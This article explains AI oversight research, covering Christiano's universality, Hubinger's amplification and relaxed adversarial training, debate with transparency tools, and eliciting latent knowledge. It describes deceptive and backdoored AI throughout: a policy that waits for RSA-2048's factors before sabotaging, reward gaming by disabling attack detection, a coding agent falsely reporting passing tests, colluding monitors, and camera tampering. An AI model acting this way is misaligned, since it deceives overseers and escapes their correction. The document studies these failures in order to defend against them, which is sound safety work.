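Christiano uses "nice" to mean roughly that Φ is simple to define and that the observer learns a finite number of estimates, each only to within some margin. The margin matters when X refers to the overseer itself. For example, let X be 1 if the overseer's estimate of X is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Any estimate the overseer gives is then wrong, and an observer who knew the estimate exactly could correct it. But if the observer knows it only approximately, the overseer can give an estimate so close to 0.5 that the observer can't tell whether it is below 0.5. Christiano thinks this kind of restriction is the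 minimum needed to avoid a paradox, but isn't sure the whole condition is exactly right.

### Trust from whose point of view?

The definition depends heavily on who the observer is. The overseer must know every fact the observer knows, or the observer would sometimes have reason to overrule the overseer. Christiano could not consider a debate judged by Alice universal unless he believed that Alice knew everything he knew. Similarly, a company's engineers might correctly conclude that their AI system serves its users well, judged by the engineers' own beliefs, while the users, who have different beliefs, might disagree.

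Another commenter points out that an observer who has just thought of a random number will always know something the overseer doesn't. The commenter suggests a weaker test, in which the observer need not agree with the overseer, but once it knows the overseer's estimate of X, the two sets of beliefs must tell it nothing more about X. Christiano replies with a counterexample equivalent to this one. A prize is in one of two boxes, and both the overseer and the agent know which. Only the observer knows which box Alice will open, which is the left one. Let X be 1 if Alice gets the prize and 0 if she doesn't. The overseer's estimate is 0.5, and an observer who hears only that number will also guess 0.5. If the observer then hears that the agent believes the prize is in the left box, its estimate rises to 1. The overseer therefore fails the weaker test too, because the agent's belief was informative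 even though the overseer shared it.

One could instead adopt the standpoint of an observer who knows less, such as a person with little knowledge of chemistry. Christiano thinks it should be fairly reassuring to show that this person would expect an AI system to produce good outcomes, although the system might still cause a disaster that any chemist would have predicted. He also thinks a good definition wouldn't be so roundabout, and hopes a better one will leave out the observer, probably by directly addressing what makes a belief justified. He notes that philosophers have long worked on very similar problems without enough progress for his purposes.

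An overseer can also be convincing and wrong. The equation can hold if the overseer's arguments are invalid but persuade the observer every time. Dominance requires more than persuading the observer once, because the observer must still defer after learning what the agent believes, which might include that the overseer's argument is a trick. But an observer who unwisely dismissed that warning would satisfy the condition.

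Christiano defends the subjective version by arguing that people worry about AI because they have reasons to expect something bad to happen. Suppose C designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the observer expects the backdoor to work, and A[C] is universal, then the observer also expects A[C] to know about it. C might still succeed by luck, for instance by relying on an assumption that A[C] considers silly but that turns out to be true. Someone who searched through enough computations could find one that reliably had such luck. Christiano responds by applying universality to the whole search, including the step that selects the computation.

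*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) derives a related limit by describing observers by which inputs they can tell apart. Imagine a dinner guest who can't distinguish two wines, and a sommelier who consistently gives them different names. The guest can conclude that the sommelier tells the wines apart, but can't check whether the names are right. In the paper's terms, nobody can verify that their own supervisor is adequate, and using a sharper evaluator to certify the supervisor raises the same problem one level up. This argument relies on the sommelier's answers, so it doesn't settle how much the guest could learn by watching how the sommelier reached them.

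### How much stronger than the agent?

No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some computation will always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore considers a family of overseers, with an overseer A[C] for each computation C whose resources grow with C. The family is universal for a given observer if every A[C] dominates the beliefs that any reasonable method attributes to C.

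In the idealized case, A[C] depends only on C's complexity, so two equally complex computations have the same overseer. Christiano gives the example of a debate with n rounds, which might dominate any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation. Each round of alternation is a switch between "there is a move" and "for every reply", as in planning a chess game. The case is idealized because it assumes the debaters always find the best available argument. If C has discovered something important, they can find it too without seeing C.

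Real debaters can miss arguments, so in the practical case A[C] also uses the computation C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might share weights and activations with that network throughout training. They might also refer to individual training examples or consult a transcript of what C did.

In both cases, Christiano is mainly interested in an A[C] that is slightly more powerful than C. He compares it to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program with only a modest slowdown. When a reader asked what "slightly" meant, he said one target was for an amplified team with a budget of kn to dominate a team of the same kind with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. If k were 3, the overseer would need three times as much computation as the agent, however large the agent became.

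A universal machine can reproduce a program's output without anyone understanding the program, but A[C] also has to be able to report what the program knows in a language people can use. The hint could still save the overseer a lot of work. If training tried a million candidate programs before settling on one, an overseer that receives that program doesn't have to repeat the search. Universality therefore requires an overseer to know more than the agent, but it doesn't specify how much of that advantage comes from the overseer's own ability and how much from access to the agent's computation.

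Christiano doubted that access, as people then understood it, would be enough. He didn't expect a practical overseer to be universal unless its idealized version was, and he thought none of his practical proposals was plausibly universal without another mechanism. Even the idealized versions wouldn't work with a person who could receive any input at all, since some complicated inputs would probably make the person behave badly. Restricting the inputs would make the person more reliable but also exclude knowledge that the person can apply only to large inputs. The overseer would then no longer be universal from that person's point of view.

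### Why the agent would choose well

Christiano answers the informed oversight problem by arguing that a universal overseer's rewards give the agent the right incentives, at least under certain conditions. His argument has three premises.

1. The overseer's reward for an action a is its own estimate of the action's real value: r(a) = E₁[U(a)].
2. When the agent has to choose between two actions, it chooses the one with the higher reward.
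3. For the observer, the overseer's beliefs dominate the agent's.

Suppose the agent chooses a₁ over a₂. By the second premise, a₁ has the higher reward, so by the first premise the overseer expects it to have the higher value. Dominance applies to every bounded quantity, including the difference between the two values (provided that U itself is bounded), so

E[ U(a₁) − U(a₂) | Φ ] = E[ E₁[U(a₁) − U(a₂)] | Φ ] > 0

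where Φ includes the fact that the overseer preferred a₁. The observer therefore also expects a₁ to be the better action, and continues to expect it after learning what the agent believed about either action. In the earlier plagiarism example, an overseer that shared the agent's knowledge would cut the reward for the copy from 0.90 to −1, and the agent would do best by writing its own analysis.

jessicat had asked only that the overseer's estimate of U be efficient relative to the agent. Dominance is a broader requirement because it covers every quantity. This seems excessive if the overseer only needs to score actions, but almost any fact could affect how good an action is, and it's hard to know in advance which facts an agent will find a way to use.

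Christiano describes an agent that protects a computer from attack and gets a high reward when its owner sees no sign of one. The agent can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling whatever would reveal them. The owner could record every bit that crossed the network and still not notice the difference.

The second premise depends on a strong, unstated assumption that the agent has learned to choose the better-rewarded action and will keep doing so when the overseer is no longer scoring it. This requires that there be no distribution shift, meaning that the agent's later situations resemble those in training. An agent could behave well throughout training but badly when some rare event occurs. Beforehand, it might have no belief about that event for a universal overseer to know, so a trustworthy reward is not enough to prevent this.

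### Poker, atoms and an unlabeled matrix

People often trust a method because it has worked, even if they can't follow its reasoning, so ignoring an opaque agent may not be enough for an overseer to dominate it. Suppose C searches through simple programs for one that labels a set of training images correctly, then uses it on new images. The chosen program may respond to a particular curve that tends to occur in pictures of dogs. Its success in training is a reason to think that it is detecting a real pattern, so A[C] has to know whatever the program has worked out about the new image.

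Christiano considers three computations of this form. In each, C searches for a program f that correctly answers historical questions, then uses f to answer new ones. They differ in how f works, and each is harder to oversee than the one before.

**Deduction.** Here f takes the facts of a case, adds some general rules, and makes a short series of deductions. In a poker game, one rule might be that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The overseer can follow the deductions, check how well the rules account for past hands, and use Bayes' theorem to decide how much to trust them. Suppose the overseer initially gives the rules a 1% chance of being true, and expects f to judge whether Bob is bluffing correctly 90% of the time if they are true and 50% of the time if f is only guessing. If f is right in 18 of 20 past hands, the odds that the rules are true rise from 1:99 to about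 16:1. The overseer can then apply the rules to a new hand and reach the same conclusions as f. This requires access to the training data, because the past hands are the evidence for the rules.

**A simulation with people in it.** This time f answers questions by running a physical model of a situation forward and reading off the result. The overseer can again conclude from the model's record of correct predictions that its physics is accurate. But suppose the model simulates, atom by atom, a room containing Alice and Bob. A reasonable observer might say that C has many beliefs about them, although nothing in the program refers to people. An overseer that can predict the position of every atom doesn't necessarily know that Alice is about to leave.

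To recover that fact, the overseer has to search for bridging hypotheses, which connect the low-level description to the high-level one. One hypothesis might identify a cluster of atoms as Alice and another as the door. It gains support if it explains facts that the physics alone doesn't, or if it is consistent with what the overseer already knows about people, such as that Alice can't be in two places at once. Christiano hopes that this search won't be much harder than the search for the physics, because a model that explains many facts about people must already encode part of the connection. How much the overseer has to recover also depends on which beliefs can reasonably be attributed to a simulation, and the definition doesn't specify that.

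**Alien reasoning.** Christiano's hardest example is a program that predicts whether the stock market will rise today by solving a problem about a matrix, a square table of numbers. The program has the constraints the table must satisfy but no labels for the rows and columns, which in fact correspond to propositions. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that propositions i and j are both true, so each diagonal entry is the probability of a single proposition. Proposition 0 is that the market will rise, and the program outputs the entry in row 0 and column 0 as its forecast.

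The constraints come from logic and probability. If the program's data imply that proposition i is true, then the probability that i and j are both true must equal the probability of j alone. If i and j together imply k, then the probability that i and j are both true can't exceed the probability that i and k are both true. Because a square can't be negative, the expected square of any weighted sum of the propositions' truth values must be at least zero, which makes the table a positive semidefinite matrix. Among the tables that satisfy these constraints, the program chooses the one with the largest log determinant, a single number computed from all the entries.

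The smallest useful case has two propositions. One is certain to be true, and the other, that the market will rise, has an unknown probability p. The table's rows are then (p, p) and (p, 1), and its determinant is p − p². This is largest when p is 0.5, which is a sensible forecast for someone who knows nothing about the market. With thousands of rows and a lot of data, the same procedure could make forecasts much better than guesses. The table would then also contain estimates for thousands of other propositions, perhaps including that a certain bank will fail.

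The overseer could easily learn that the program's market forecasts are good, but finding out what the other rows mean and whether to trust them is hard. Christiano can give a rough argument for why the procedure should work, but doesn't think a universal overseer could depend on finding that argument. The argument might be much harder to find than the procedure, and an understandable version might be much longer. Other methods may work well even though no clean argument for them exists.

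So the overseer has to learn from the procedure's success, and Christiano suggests comparing two explanations for it. The first is that maximizing the log determinant happens to give good market forecasts if one labels the rows in a certain way and uses the constraints that follow. The second is that tables with higher log determinants describe the world better when they have those labels. The second explains both why the program satisfies those constraints and why its forecasts succeed. If that makes it simpler overall than two separate claims, a careful Bayesian would favor it and begin to trust the rest of the table.

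Christiano calls this discussion speculative because he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies to such a case. He is more optimistic about a program that designs another program and trusts it for good reasons. An overseer that dominates the designer should understand those reasons and can use them to understand the new program. He worries much more about opaque methods that simply work.

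### Recovering the facts without the whole mechanism

To dominate a computation, an overseer has to recover whatever knowledge the computation contains, but it doesn't have to reconstruct every step. Christiano's example is linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. Running a regression is far easier than choosing all the coefficients by hand, but the result probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. The overseer has to recover a model's knowledge whether or not that knowledge is dangerous, so it can't look only for signs of bad intentions.

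In some cases, an overseer can rely on an intuition just because it works. Christiano considers the mathematician Ramanujan, who had intuitions about which theorems were true. Other people could learn to trust these intuitions by checking several of them against proofs. Trusting them is harder to justify when they support claims that nobody can check. A Bayesian could still believe those claims if "Ramanujan's intuitions are true" were a simpler hypothesis than "Ramanujan's intuitions are true only when someone can check them".

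But more checking would not help the overseer choose between those two hypotheses, because both predict that every checked claim will be true. If the overseer initially considers the first nine times as likely as the second, it will still do so after a million successful checks. One commenter worries that this is too much doubt for a scheme that relies on such judgments many times. Christiano replies that an intuition that fails outside the checkable cases usually does no great harm. It becomes dangerous if the process behind it is giving true answers to earn trust that it will later exploit. In that case, the relevant fact is inside the process but not in any of its answers, so dominating the process requires finding out what is going on inside it.

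### Later versions of the idea

Hubinger describes universality as a property of a single system. A system has it if the beliefs it states are as informative to an observer as beliefs attributed to it in any other way. This is close to a definition of honesty. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Christiano says this version is probably better in the long run but harder to use in his arguments. He adds that Geoffrey Irving, then at OpenAI, had been calling a similar property "belief closure". Very simple devices also have the property. A streetlight that comes on at dusk signals all the information it has, which is whether it is dark. It would be useless as an overseer, so the definition would also need a requirement about how much the system knows.

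The later paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) deals more directly with the missing account of Bayesian reasoning. Ordinary probability theory doesn't describe someone who is unsure of the result of a calculation they haven't done. The paper studies a hypothetical estimator G that estimates the value of a mathematical expression from the arguments it has received. In one example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. Without any calculations, G should estimate each digit at 4.5, for a total of 90. If it then receives a proof that the first of these digits is 5, its estimate of Y should rise to 90.5.

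The authors' main principle is that G shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. One way to express this is

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′)

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set taken from it. Before seeing the proof about the first digit, G should expect its later estimate to be 90, the same as its current one. The equation has much the same form as dominance, with a less informed set of beliefs deferring to a better informed one. But both sets of beliefs come from the same estimator, so there is no agent whose beliefs someone has to interpret.

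G can satisfy the equation without being a good estimator, because it could treat any question about its own estimates as a special case and return whatever answer makes the two sides match. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider an objective test, which requires G's errors to be uncorrelated with certain predictors over a known range of problems. They prove that for one family of problems, involving products of normally distributed variables, computing a linear estimator that passes the test exactly is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Estimators that pass approximately can be efficient under some assumptions about the predictors, but the general case remains open.

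The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where much of this work took place, hopes to use its theory to describe the algorithms inside a model during training. If that worked, developers could flag deception or attempts to game the reward, and train against them. ARC's list of requirements includes a mathematical definition of good behaviour to aim for and, optionally, a way to tell whether a model's outputs look good for the right reasons.

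## How could an overseer keep up with the agent it inspects?

Christiano wanted an overseer slightly more powerful than its agent. That is hard to arrange when the agent is the most capable system its developers have. Hubinger proposes building the overseer from the agent's own line of models. A person may not be able to understand a new model alone, but might with help from many copies of a slightly older one.

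Hubinger calls the model M. Its amplified version, Amp(M), is a person who answers questions with M's help.

### Each model helps inspect the next

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, combines inspection with several ways of training a model. One of them, imitative amplification, works in a loop:

1. A person with interpretability tools inspects the first model, M₀, which has to be simple enough to understand without an AI's help.
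2. The person answers questions with M₀'s help. Developers train a second model, M₁, to give the answers that this pair, Amp(M₀), would give.
3. Amp(M₀) inspects M₁ for deception or anything else that could lead to a catastrophe.
4. If M₁ passes, it becomes the new helper. Amp(M₁) provides the answers for M₂ to imitate, and then inspects M₂.

Suppose a person with M₀'s help takes a day to review one program, and M₁ learns to produce the same review in a minute. In a day with M₁, the person can gather hundreds of reviews, enough to judge a large system made of many programs. M₂ then learns to judge such a system in a minute. The overseer's abilities grow along with the agent's, and at each step the overseer is at least as capable as whatever the agent learned to imitate. The agent may still overtake the overseer, for instance by finding a much more compact way to do the same work. Hubinger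 thinks the method needs some of this compression to compete with other ways of building AI.

Imitation also limits which problems the agent can solve. With perfect training, M would imitate an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so it won't solve a problem if the solution takes a flash of insight that no such tree can reproduce. Developers could instead reward M for answers that Amp(M) approves of. M might then have ideas that no person would have had, but it would also gain by fooling the person, and Hubinger warns that it could become more likely to hide facts or obscure its internals. The overseer therefore keeps up automatically only with an agent that copies it, because training an agent by rewarding results doesn't tie its ability to the overseer's.

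The loop works only if every step preserves both alignment and understanding. Hubinger's earlier post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, treats these as separate problems. The recursion problem is that Amp(M) relies on M, so if M misbehaves, Amp(M) may misbehave too. The oversight problem is that even an aligned Amp(M) may fail to find or correct what is wrong with M.

Errors could build up over a chain of inspections. As a rough calculation, if each inspection has a 2% chance of missing a serious fault, and the chances are independent, a chain of 20 has only a 67% chance of catching every serious fault (0.98²⁰). In practice the chances would not be independent, because a faulty model that passes becomes the helper for the next inspection and makes that inspection more likely to fail.

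Hubinger's answer to the recursion problem is to keep people involved, at least in the early rounds, and to catch faults before they grow. The overseer only has to cope with the bad models that training could reach from a good one, rather than every bad model that could exist.

It isn't enough for the overseer to be stronger than the agent, because hiding deception may be easier than finding it, as with the messages hidden in pictures of cats. Hubinger therefore suggests checking for a simpler property that rules deception out, and his main candidate is myopia. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to the answer Amp(M) would give, and ignores the answer's consequences, so it has no reason to mislead anyone now to gain something later. Verifying myopia might take much less skill than uncovering a well-hidden plan, but it would still require tools that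 can tell a myopic model from one that only behaves myopically.

The timing of the inspection matters too. Inspecting a model after training lets developers throw it away and start over, which the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf. But by then a deceptive model may have learned to trick the inspection tools. The table compares four of the proposals.

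| Proposal | Who inspects the model | When | A weakness Hubinger identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with transparency tools | People with tools | After training | A deceptive model may trick the tools |
| Imitative amplification with intermittent oversight | A person helped by an earlier model | Whenever the imitation target changes | Deception may begin between inspections, and the model may then hide it |
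| Imitative amplification with relaxed adversarial training | A person helped by the model | Throughout training, as part of the model's score | The model may learn to pass the inspection without meeting the condition |
| Debate with transparency tools | The opposing debater | During each debate | Debaters may have few examples of deception to learn from |

### Debaters with access to each other's internals

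Hubinger describes a debate between two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, with two additions to the usual format. One is cross-examination: Bob can question a copy of Alice from two moves earlier, and the judge sees the answers. This makes it harder for Alice to make contradictory claims in different lines of argument.

The second addition gives the debaters transparency tools. Alice can inspect the internals of an earlier copy of Bob, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deception or other dangerous reasoning. Suppose Bob is the coding agent that repaired the delivery charges, and says that all the tests passed. Alice examines the copy of Bob that made this claim and reports that its internal states don't match those of a model repeating a real test result. Alice searches Bob's activations so that the judge doesn't have to, but the judge must still decide whether her evidence supports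 her accusation, because she could also win with a false one.

Hubinger has two doubts about this. In a debate, the second debater must defend whatever position the first one left, so it will often argue for things it doesn't believe. An inspector that looks for any sign of deception would find it in a debater that was only arguing the side it was given. The overseer needs a test that permits such arguments but still rules out a model that is deceiving its developers. The test could require that a debater care only about winning the current debate, but this may be hard to enforce.

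The other doubt is how debaters would learn to use the tools. They have to learn how to inspect a model, that doing so can win debates, and what bad behaviour looks like in a model's internal computation. To get examples of successful detection, developers would seemingly have to produce deceptive models, which is what they are trying to avoid. They could plant deception in a small model, but then they would have to assume that the debaters' skill carries over to deception that arises on its own.

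### What Google DeepMind expects from its assistants

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), also uses AI systems to help oversee other AI systems. It starts from the principle of informed oversight: developers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI system "knew" when it produced an output, and always judged correctly whether to endorse that output. The plan's more modest goal, amplified oversight, is for a person's feedback on a single output to be as good as if the person understood all the system's reasons for it and could reflect on them without limit.

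Their example is a legal contract of several thousand pages. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that it does what the client wanted. If a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a lawyer can quickly judge whether the flaw is real, even if both systems are much better than the lawyer at drafting contracts. But this works only for flaws that someone can point to. Shah and colleagues note that a system may have learned to act on statistical patterns with no short description in words, and that oversight has to account for such reasons even when nobody can state them.

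Looking inside the system could help. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability will eventually give overseers information about a system's reasoning, show whether its explanations match that reasoning, and expose systems that only pretend to be aligned. In 2025 they wrote that the field was still too young to have made any of this possible. Two later experiments bear on whether AI assistants can make use of internals. In one, Karvonen and colleagues' agent gained nothing from activation-reading tools. In the other, an observer that could read the conversation as well as the internals caught Qwen3.6-27B's false claim. Neither experiment ran the loop for more than one step, so neither shows whether trust and understanding would last through several generations of models.

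Researchers have tested debate more thoroughly, with mixed results. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped human judges when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate copies of themselves, which raised a judge's accuracy by about 4%. In both studies, the debaters could read and quote from a text that the judge could not read. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge model directly.

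These debates were about texts and questions, and the debaters did not inspect one another's internals. The reading tests are still comparable in one respect, because a debater with access to activations would also have evidence that the judge lacks. However, a judge can check a quotation by reading it but can't check a list of activations that way. Irving and Askell suggested in 2019 that debate helps only judges who already have some minimum level of ability. If so, an overseer can be weaker than the agent but must still be able to follow the evidence.

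### Can the overseer trust its helpers?

A common objection to all these schemes is that they assume some of what they are supposed to provide. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, notes that most alignment schemes implicitly depend on helper systems that are already aligned. If developers can't tell whether the agent is trustworthy, it isn't obvious how they could tell whether a closely related overseer is.

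Shah and colleagues warn that an AI monitor may itself be misaligned and choose not to report another system's bad action, so any argument that monitoring makes a system safe has to account for possible collusion. Hubinger's loop seems especially vulnerable to collusion because the helper and the agent come from the same line of models. A flaw that led the agent to deceive people might also lead the helper to cover for the agent.

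Even a loyal helper can fail. FAR AI argues that machine learning systems are exploitable by default, meaning that a hard enough search will find inputs that make them go wrong. Training is such a search, so if the agent's reward depends on a helper's verdict, training will tend to find outputs or internal states that the helper wrongly approves, even if neither system intends harm. The problem may be persistent, as it has been in image recognition. Shah and colleagues cite a count of more than 9,000 papers on making image classifiers robust to such inputs, yet anyone with access to a classifier's internals can still easily find images that fool it.

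The loop partly answers this objection by starting with a model that a person can understand without a helper. If every inspection is good enough, people can then extend trust from each model to the next. Developers can also keep using an older helper they have reason to trust, but the older it is, the further it falls behind the agent. Researchers at FAR AI are more interested in schemes that would still work if their helpers had exploitable flaws. They consider these schemes promising and neglected, but in need of more work.

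### A policy that waits for RSA-2048

Suppose the chain holds and the overseer knows everything the agent knows when it produces each output. The overseer can then show that those outputs are fine, but the agent may behave differently on inputs it has not yet received.

Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody had published when he gave the example. A small version of the problem uses 3,233, the product of the primes 53 and 61. Multiplying 53 by 61 is easy, but finding them from 3,233 takes some searching. For a 617-digit number, a computer can still do the multiplication almost instantly, but nobody can complete the search.

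A policy could behave well unless its input contains the two factors of RSA-2048, which it can check for with very little computation. Testers can't produce such an input without first factoring the number, so the policy will pass every test they can run. But somebody may eventually publish the factors, and the policy will then start to misbehave.

The same trick works with any condition that is easier to recognise than to bring about. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* mentions a policy that waits until 2030 to misbehave, and another that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Testers know that RSA-2048 has factors, but they don't know whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists, so they can't be sure that any input would make the second policy misbehave.

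If the agent is deliberately waiting for a signal, an overseer that knows everything the agent knows will also know about the signal. But an agent can be dangerous without having such a plan. It may be sincere today and become deceptive after thinking longer or learning more about its situation. The overseer then needs to know what the agent would do in those circumstances, which the agent itself may not know.

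Hubinger concludes that universality is stronger than necessary in one respect, because Amp(M) needs better beliefs than M only about whatever matters for oversight. Most of the relevant questions are about M's own workings, however, and on these Amp(M) must have better beliefs than M does. An overseer with good enough tools for studying the agent could meet this condition without being better than the agent at chemistry or programming.

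Ordinary testing can't replace this knowledge. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in n training steps and then runs for m steps in deployment. If the two kinds of step are alike, and the overseer starts out considering every failure rate equally likely, the chance of at least one unacceptable action in deployment is

m / (m + n + 1)

After a million good training steps, the chance of a disaster is about 0.1% for a deployment of 1,000 steps and about 50% for a deployment of a million. Hubinger considers the starting assumption pessimistic, and the risk is lower if a disaster takes several bad actions; if it takes two, the chance for the longer deployment falls to roughly 25%. But the formula assumes that the model can't distinguish training from deployment. A policy that changes its behavior when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 can distinguish them, so a million good steps without the factors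 are no evidence of what it will do when they appear.

### Describing a situation instead of producing it

In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which a model behaves badly, and developers train the model to behave better on them. If a model behaves badly only on inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048, the adversary can't produce one, because it can't factor the number. Christiano proposed that the adversary should only have to describe such an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". This description is called a pseudo-input, and Hubinger writes it as α.

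In the simplest version, Adv(M) is the description that Amp(M) gives when someone asks where M is most likely to act unacceptably. C(M, α) is Amp(M)'s answer when someone asks whether M is unacceptable on α, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. (C no longer stands for the computation under oversight.) The model's penalty is

L_M = C(M, Adv(M))

This version penalises a model equally for a danger that will almost certainly arise and one that almost certainly won't. It also has to exclude unfair descriptions. If the adversary could describe inputs as "those that would make M want to kill everyone", every model would fail. Hubinger therefore takes probabilities into account:

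L_M = P_M( Adv(M)(x) | x ∼ deploy ) · P_M( C(M, x) | Adv(M)(x), x ∼ deploy )

x ∼ deploy means that x is an input the model receives in deployment. Adv(M)(x) means that x fits the adversary's description, and C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. P_M(A | B) is Amp(M)'s estimate of the probability of A given B. The first factor is therefore the estimated chance that a deployment input fits the description, and the second is the estimated chance that M then behaves unacceptably.

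Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will publish the factors of RSA-2048 during the deployment, and that 100 inputs in every million would then contain them. The expected number is 5 per million, so the first factor is 0.000005. Inside M, the overseer finds a mechanism that multiplies pairs of large numbers and compares the result with RSA-2048. It is 90% sure that a match would make M sabotage its task. The penalty is

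L_M = 0.000005 × 0.9 = 0.0000045

or 4.5 unacceptable responses per million inputs. The table compares this with two other descriptions the adversary might choose.

| Description α | Inputs per million that fit | Chance that M behaves unacceptably on one | Expected unacceptable responses per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Gives the year as 2030 | 300,000 | 0.00001 | 3 |
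| Any input on which M behaves unacceptably | 8 | 1 | 8 |

Of the first two, the factors are the better choice for the adversary. If retraining removes the mechanism and lowers the overseer's estimate from 0.9 to 0.01, the expected number of bad responses falls to 0.05, and the adversary will switch to the year 2030.

The tiny penalty of 0.0000045 averages over two very different outcomes. In a deployment of a million inputs, there is a 95% chance that the factors never appear. If they appear, the overseer expects M to sabotage about 90 responses. Hubinger also suggests treating the deployment as a fixed set of inputs, which suits this case better. The chance that any sabotage occurs is then 0.05 × 0.9, or 4.5%, which few developers would accept if the sabotage could be catastrophic.

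The third description in the table gives the correct total without identifying any danger. The product can never exceed the true rate of unacceptable behaviour, and it equals that rate when the description covers every case. "Any input on which M behaves unacceptably" covers every case by definition, but the overseer must still work out the figure of 8 without knowing where to look. A separate adversary is still useful because developers can reward it for finding specific situations that the overseer can check.

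The scheme therefore moves much of the difficulty from finding bad inputs to estimating probabilities. Amp(M) can't collect a sample of inputs that contain the factors and see what M does with them. It would also be assigning a probability to the result of a calculation that nobody has run, which ordinary probability theory doesn't cover. To work around this, Hubinger proposes asking Amp(M) the most it would pay for a contract that returns $1 if A and B are both true, and refunds the price if B is false. If Amp(M) would pay up to 90 cents, its estimate is 90%. The contract gives the estimate a clear meaning but doesn't ensure that it is accurate.

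He hopes the estimates could be good enough for two reasons. If M can't detect a condition, that condition shouldn't affect M's behavior, so Amp(M) can ignore it. And since Amp(M) includes M, it should be able to detect any condition that M can. The second reason depends on the overseer being able to extract the information M has, which is the problem that universality is meant to define.

The overseer can also start out suspicious and refuse to approve a model until it understands the model well enough to be confident that it would have noticed a problem. It then doesn't have to prove that a bad model is bad. But this approach requires a model that developers can find without too much extra effort, that performs about as well as its competitors, and whose internals are clear enough to convince Amp(M) that it is safe. If no such model exists, the overseer will reject everything. Hubinger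 considers this requirement the most critical condition.

Developers could try to help an overseer keep up by improving their tools, choosing a more transparent design, or rewarding models for being easy to understand, although a reward based on inspection might instead teach models to hide things. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* lists what the overseer would most need to learn: which facts about the world the model uses, what its decisions depend on most, how it would act in situations nobody can create, and what goal, if any, it is pursuing. For the policy in the example, learning what its decisions depend on most might be enough. An overseer that saw how heavily M's output depends on one multiplication would know that something was wrong without having to factor anything.

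Latent adversarial training, a newer method, also avoids having to produce the dangerous input. It searches for harmful changes to the model's activations instead of its inputs. Shah and colleagues discuss it as a defence against users who try to get around a model's safeguards. In principle, an adversary could put M into the state it would be in after recognising the factors, without knowing what they are. But it would have to find that state among an enormous number of others, many of which no real input would cause. Shah and colleagues doubt that training can make models completely robust, and want developers to combine such methods with other safeguards.

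### Inspecting how the agent came about

Training could produce something like Hubinger's lookup table, which deceives people without scheming. Suppose that over thousands of weight updates, a model tries many ways of reporting a failed repair, and overseers approve more often when the report opens with a long list of passing tests. Later training turns this opening into a habit. The finished model retains only the result of that search. It puts the list first without representing anywhere that this misleads people, so an overseer that looks for a belief about deception won't find one.

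Shah and colleagues deal with this by defining what a system "knows" very broadly, to include habits built in by training, which are like a person's unconscious biases. In one of their examples, a trading system earns reward for making money and loses it only when someone catches it trading on inside information. Training may favour a version that sincerely believes its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent step. An overseer that examined only the system's beliefs about its own conduct might conclude that it was honest, but the training record would show that it had earned rewards for undetected fraud.

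Hubinger therefore suggests that the overseer inspect the training process as well as its product, by checking runs of successive models. Let r be the smallest number of training steps after which a model could fool the overseer into thinking it acceptable. Starting from a model Mᵢ that the overseer trusts, developers train for r − 1 steps and then stop. Amp(Mᵢ) inspects the models from Mᵢ₊₁ to Mᵢ₊ᵣ₋₁, looking for where unacceptable behaviour first appeared, and developers retrain from just before that point.

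If r is 1,025, the run contains 1,024 models, and the overseer can find the change in about ten inspections by checking the middle model, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This shortcut assumes that a fault stays visible once it has appeared. If training produces a way to mislead the overseer and then turns it into an innocent-looking habit, the last model may seem fine, and the overseer could skip the models in which the problem was visible. To rule this out, it would have to inspect far more of the run, perhaps all 1,024 models.

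The method also needs a reliable estimate of r. If developers think r is 1,025 and it is really 200, some of the models they inspect will already be able to fool the overseer. Gradual training makes this less likely, and Shah and colleagues also rely on general capabilities improving without large jumps. But an agent can fool a particular overseer without such a jump, since it may only have to find a single weakness.

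## Will a model trained to read activations report what the agent knows?

All the schemes for helping an overseer keep up with its agent depend on turning the agent's internal states into statements people can use. Developers could train a model to do this by rewarding correct answers to questions about the agent's activations, but they can reward only answers they can check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a model trained this way may learn to tell people what they would have believed anyway.

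### Two reporters with the same score

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by operating a building full of locks, sensors and other machinery. The system uses a predictor, which takes the camera's view of the room and a sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond but leave the camera showing a picture of it, so that the two videos look the same.

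To predict the video, the predictor must have worked out that something would interfere with the camera. So the developers add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, such as when a weak AI operates the building and makes only clumsy attempts at tampering. They hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

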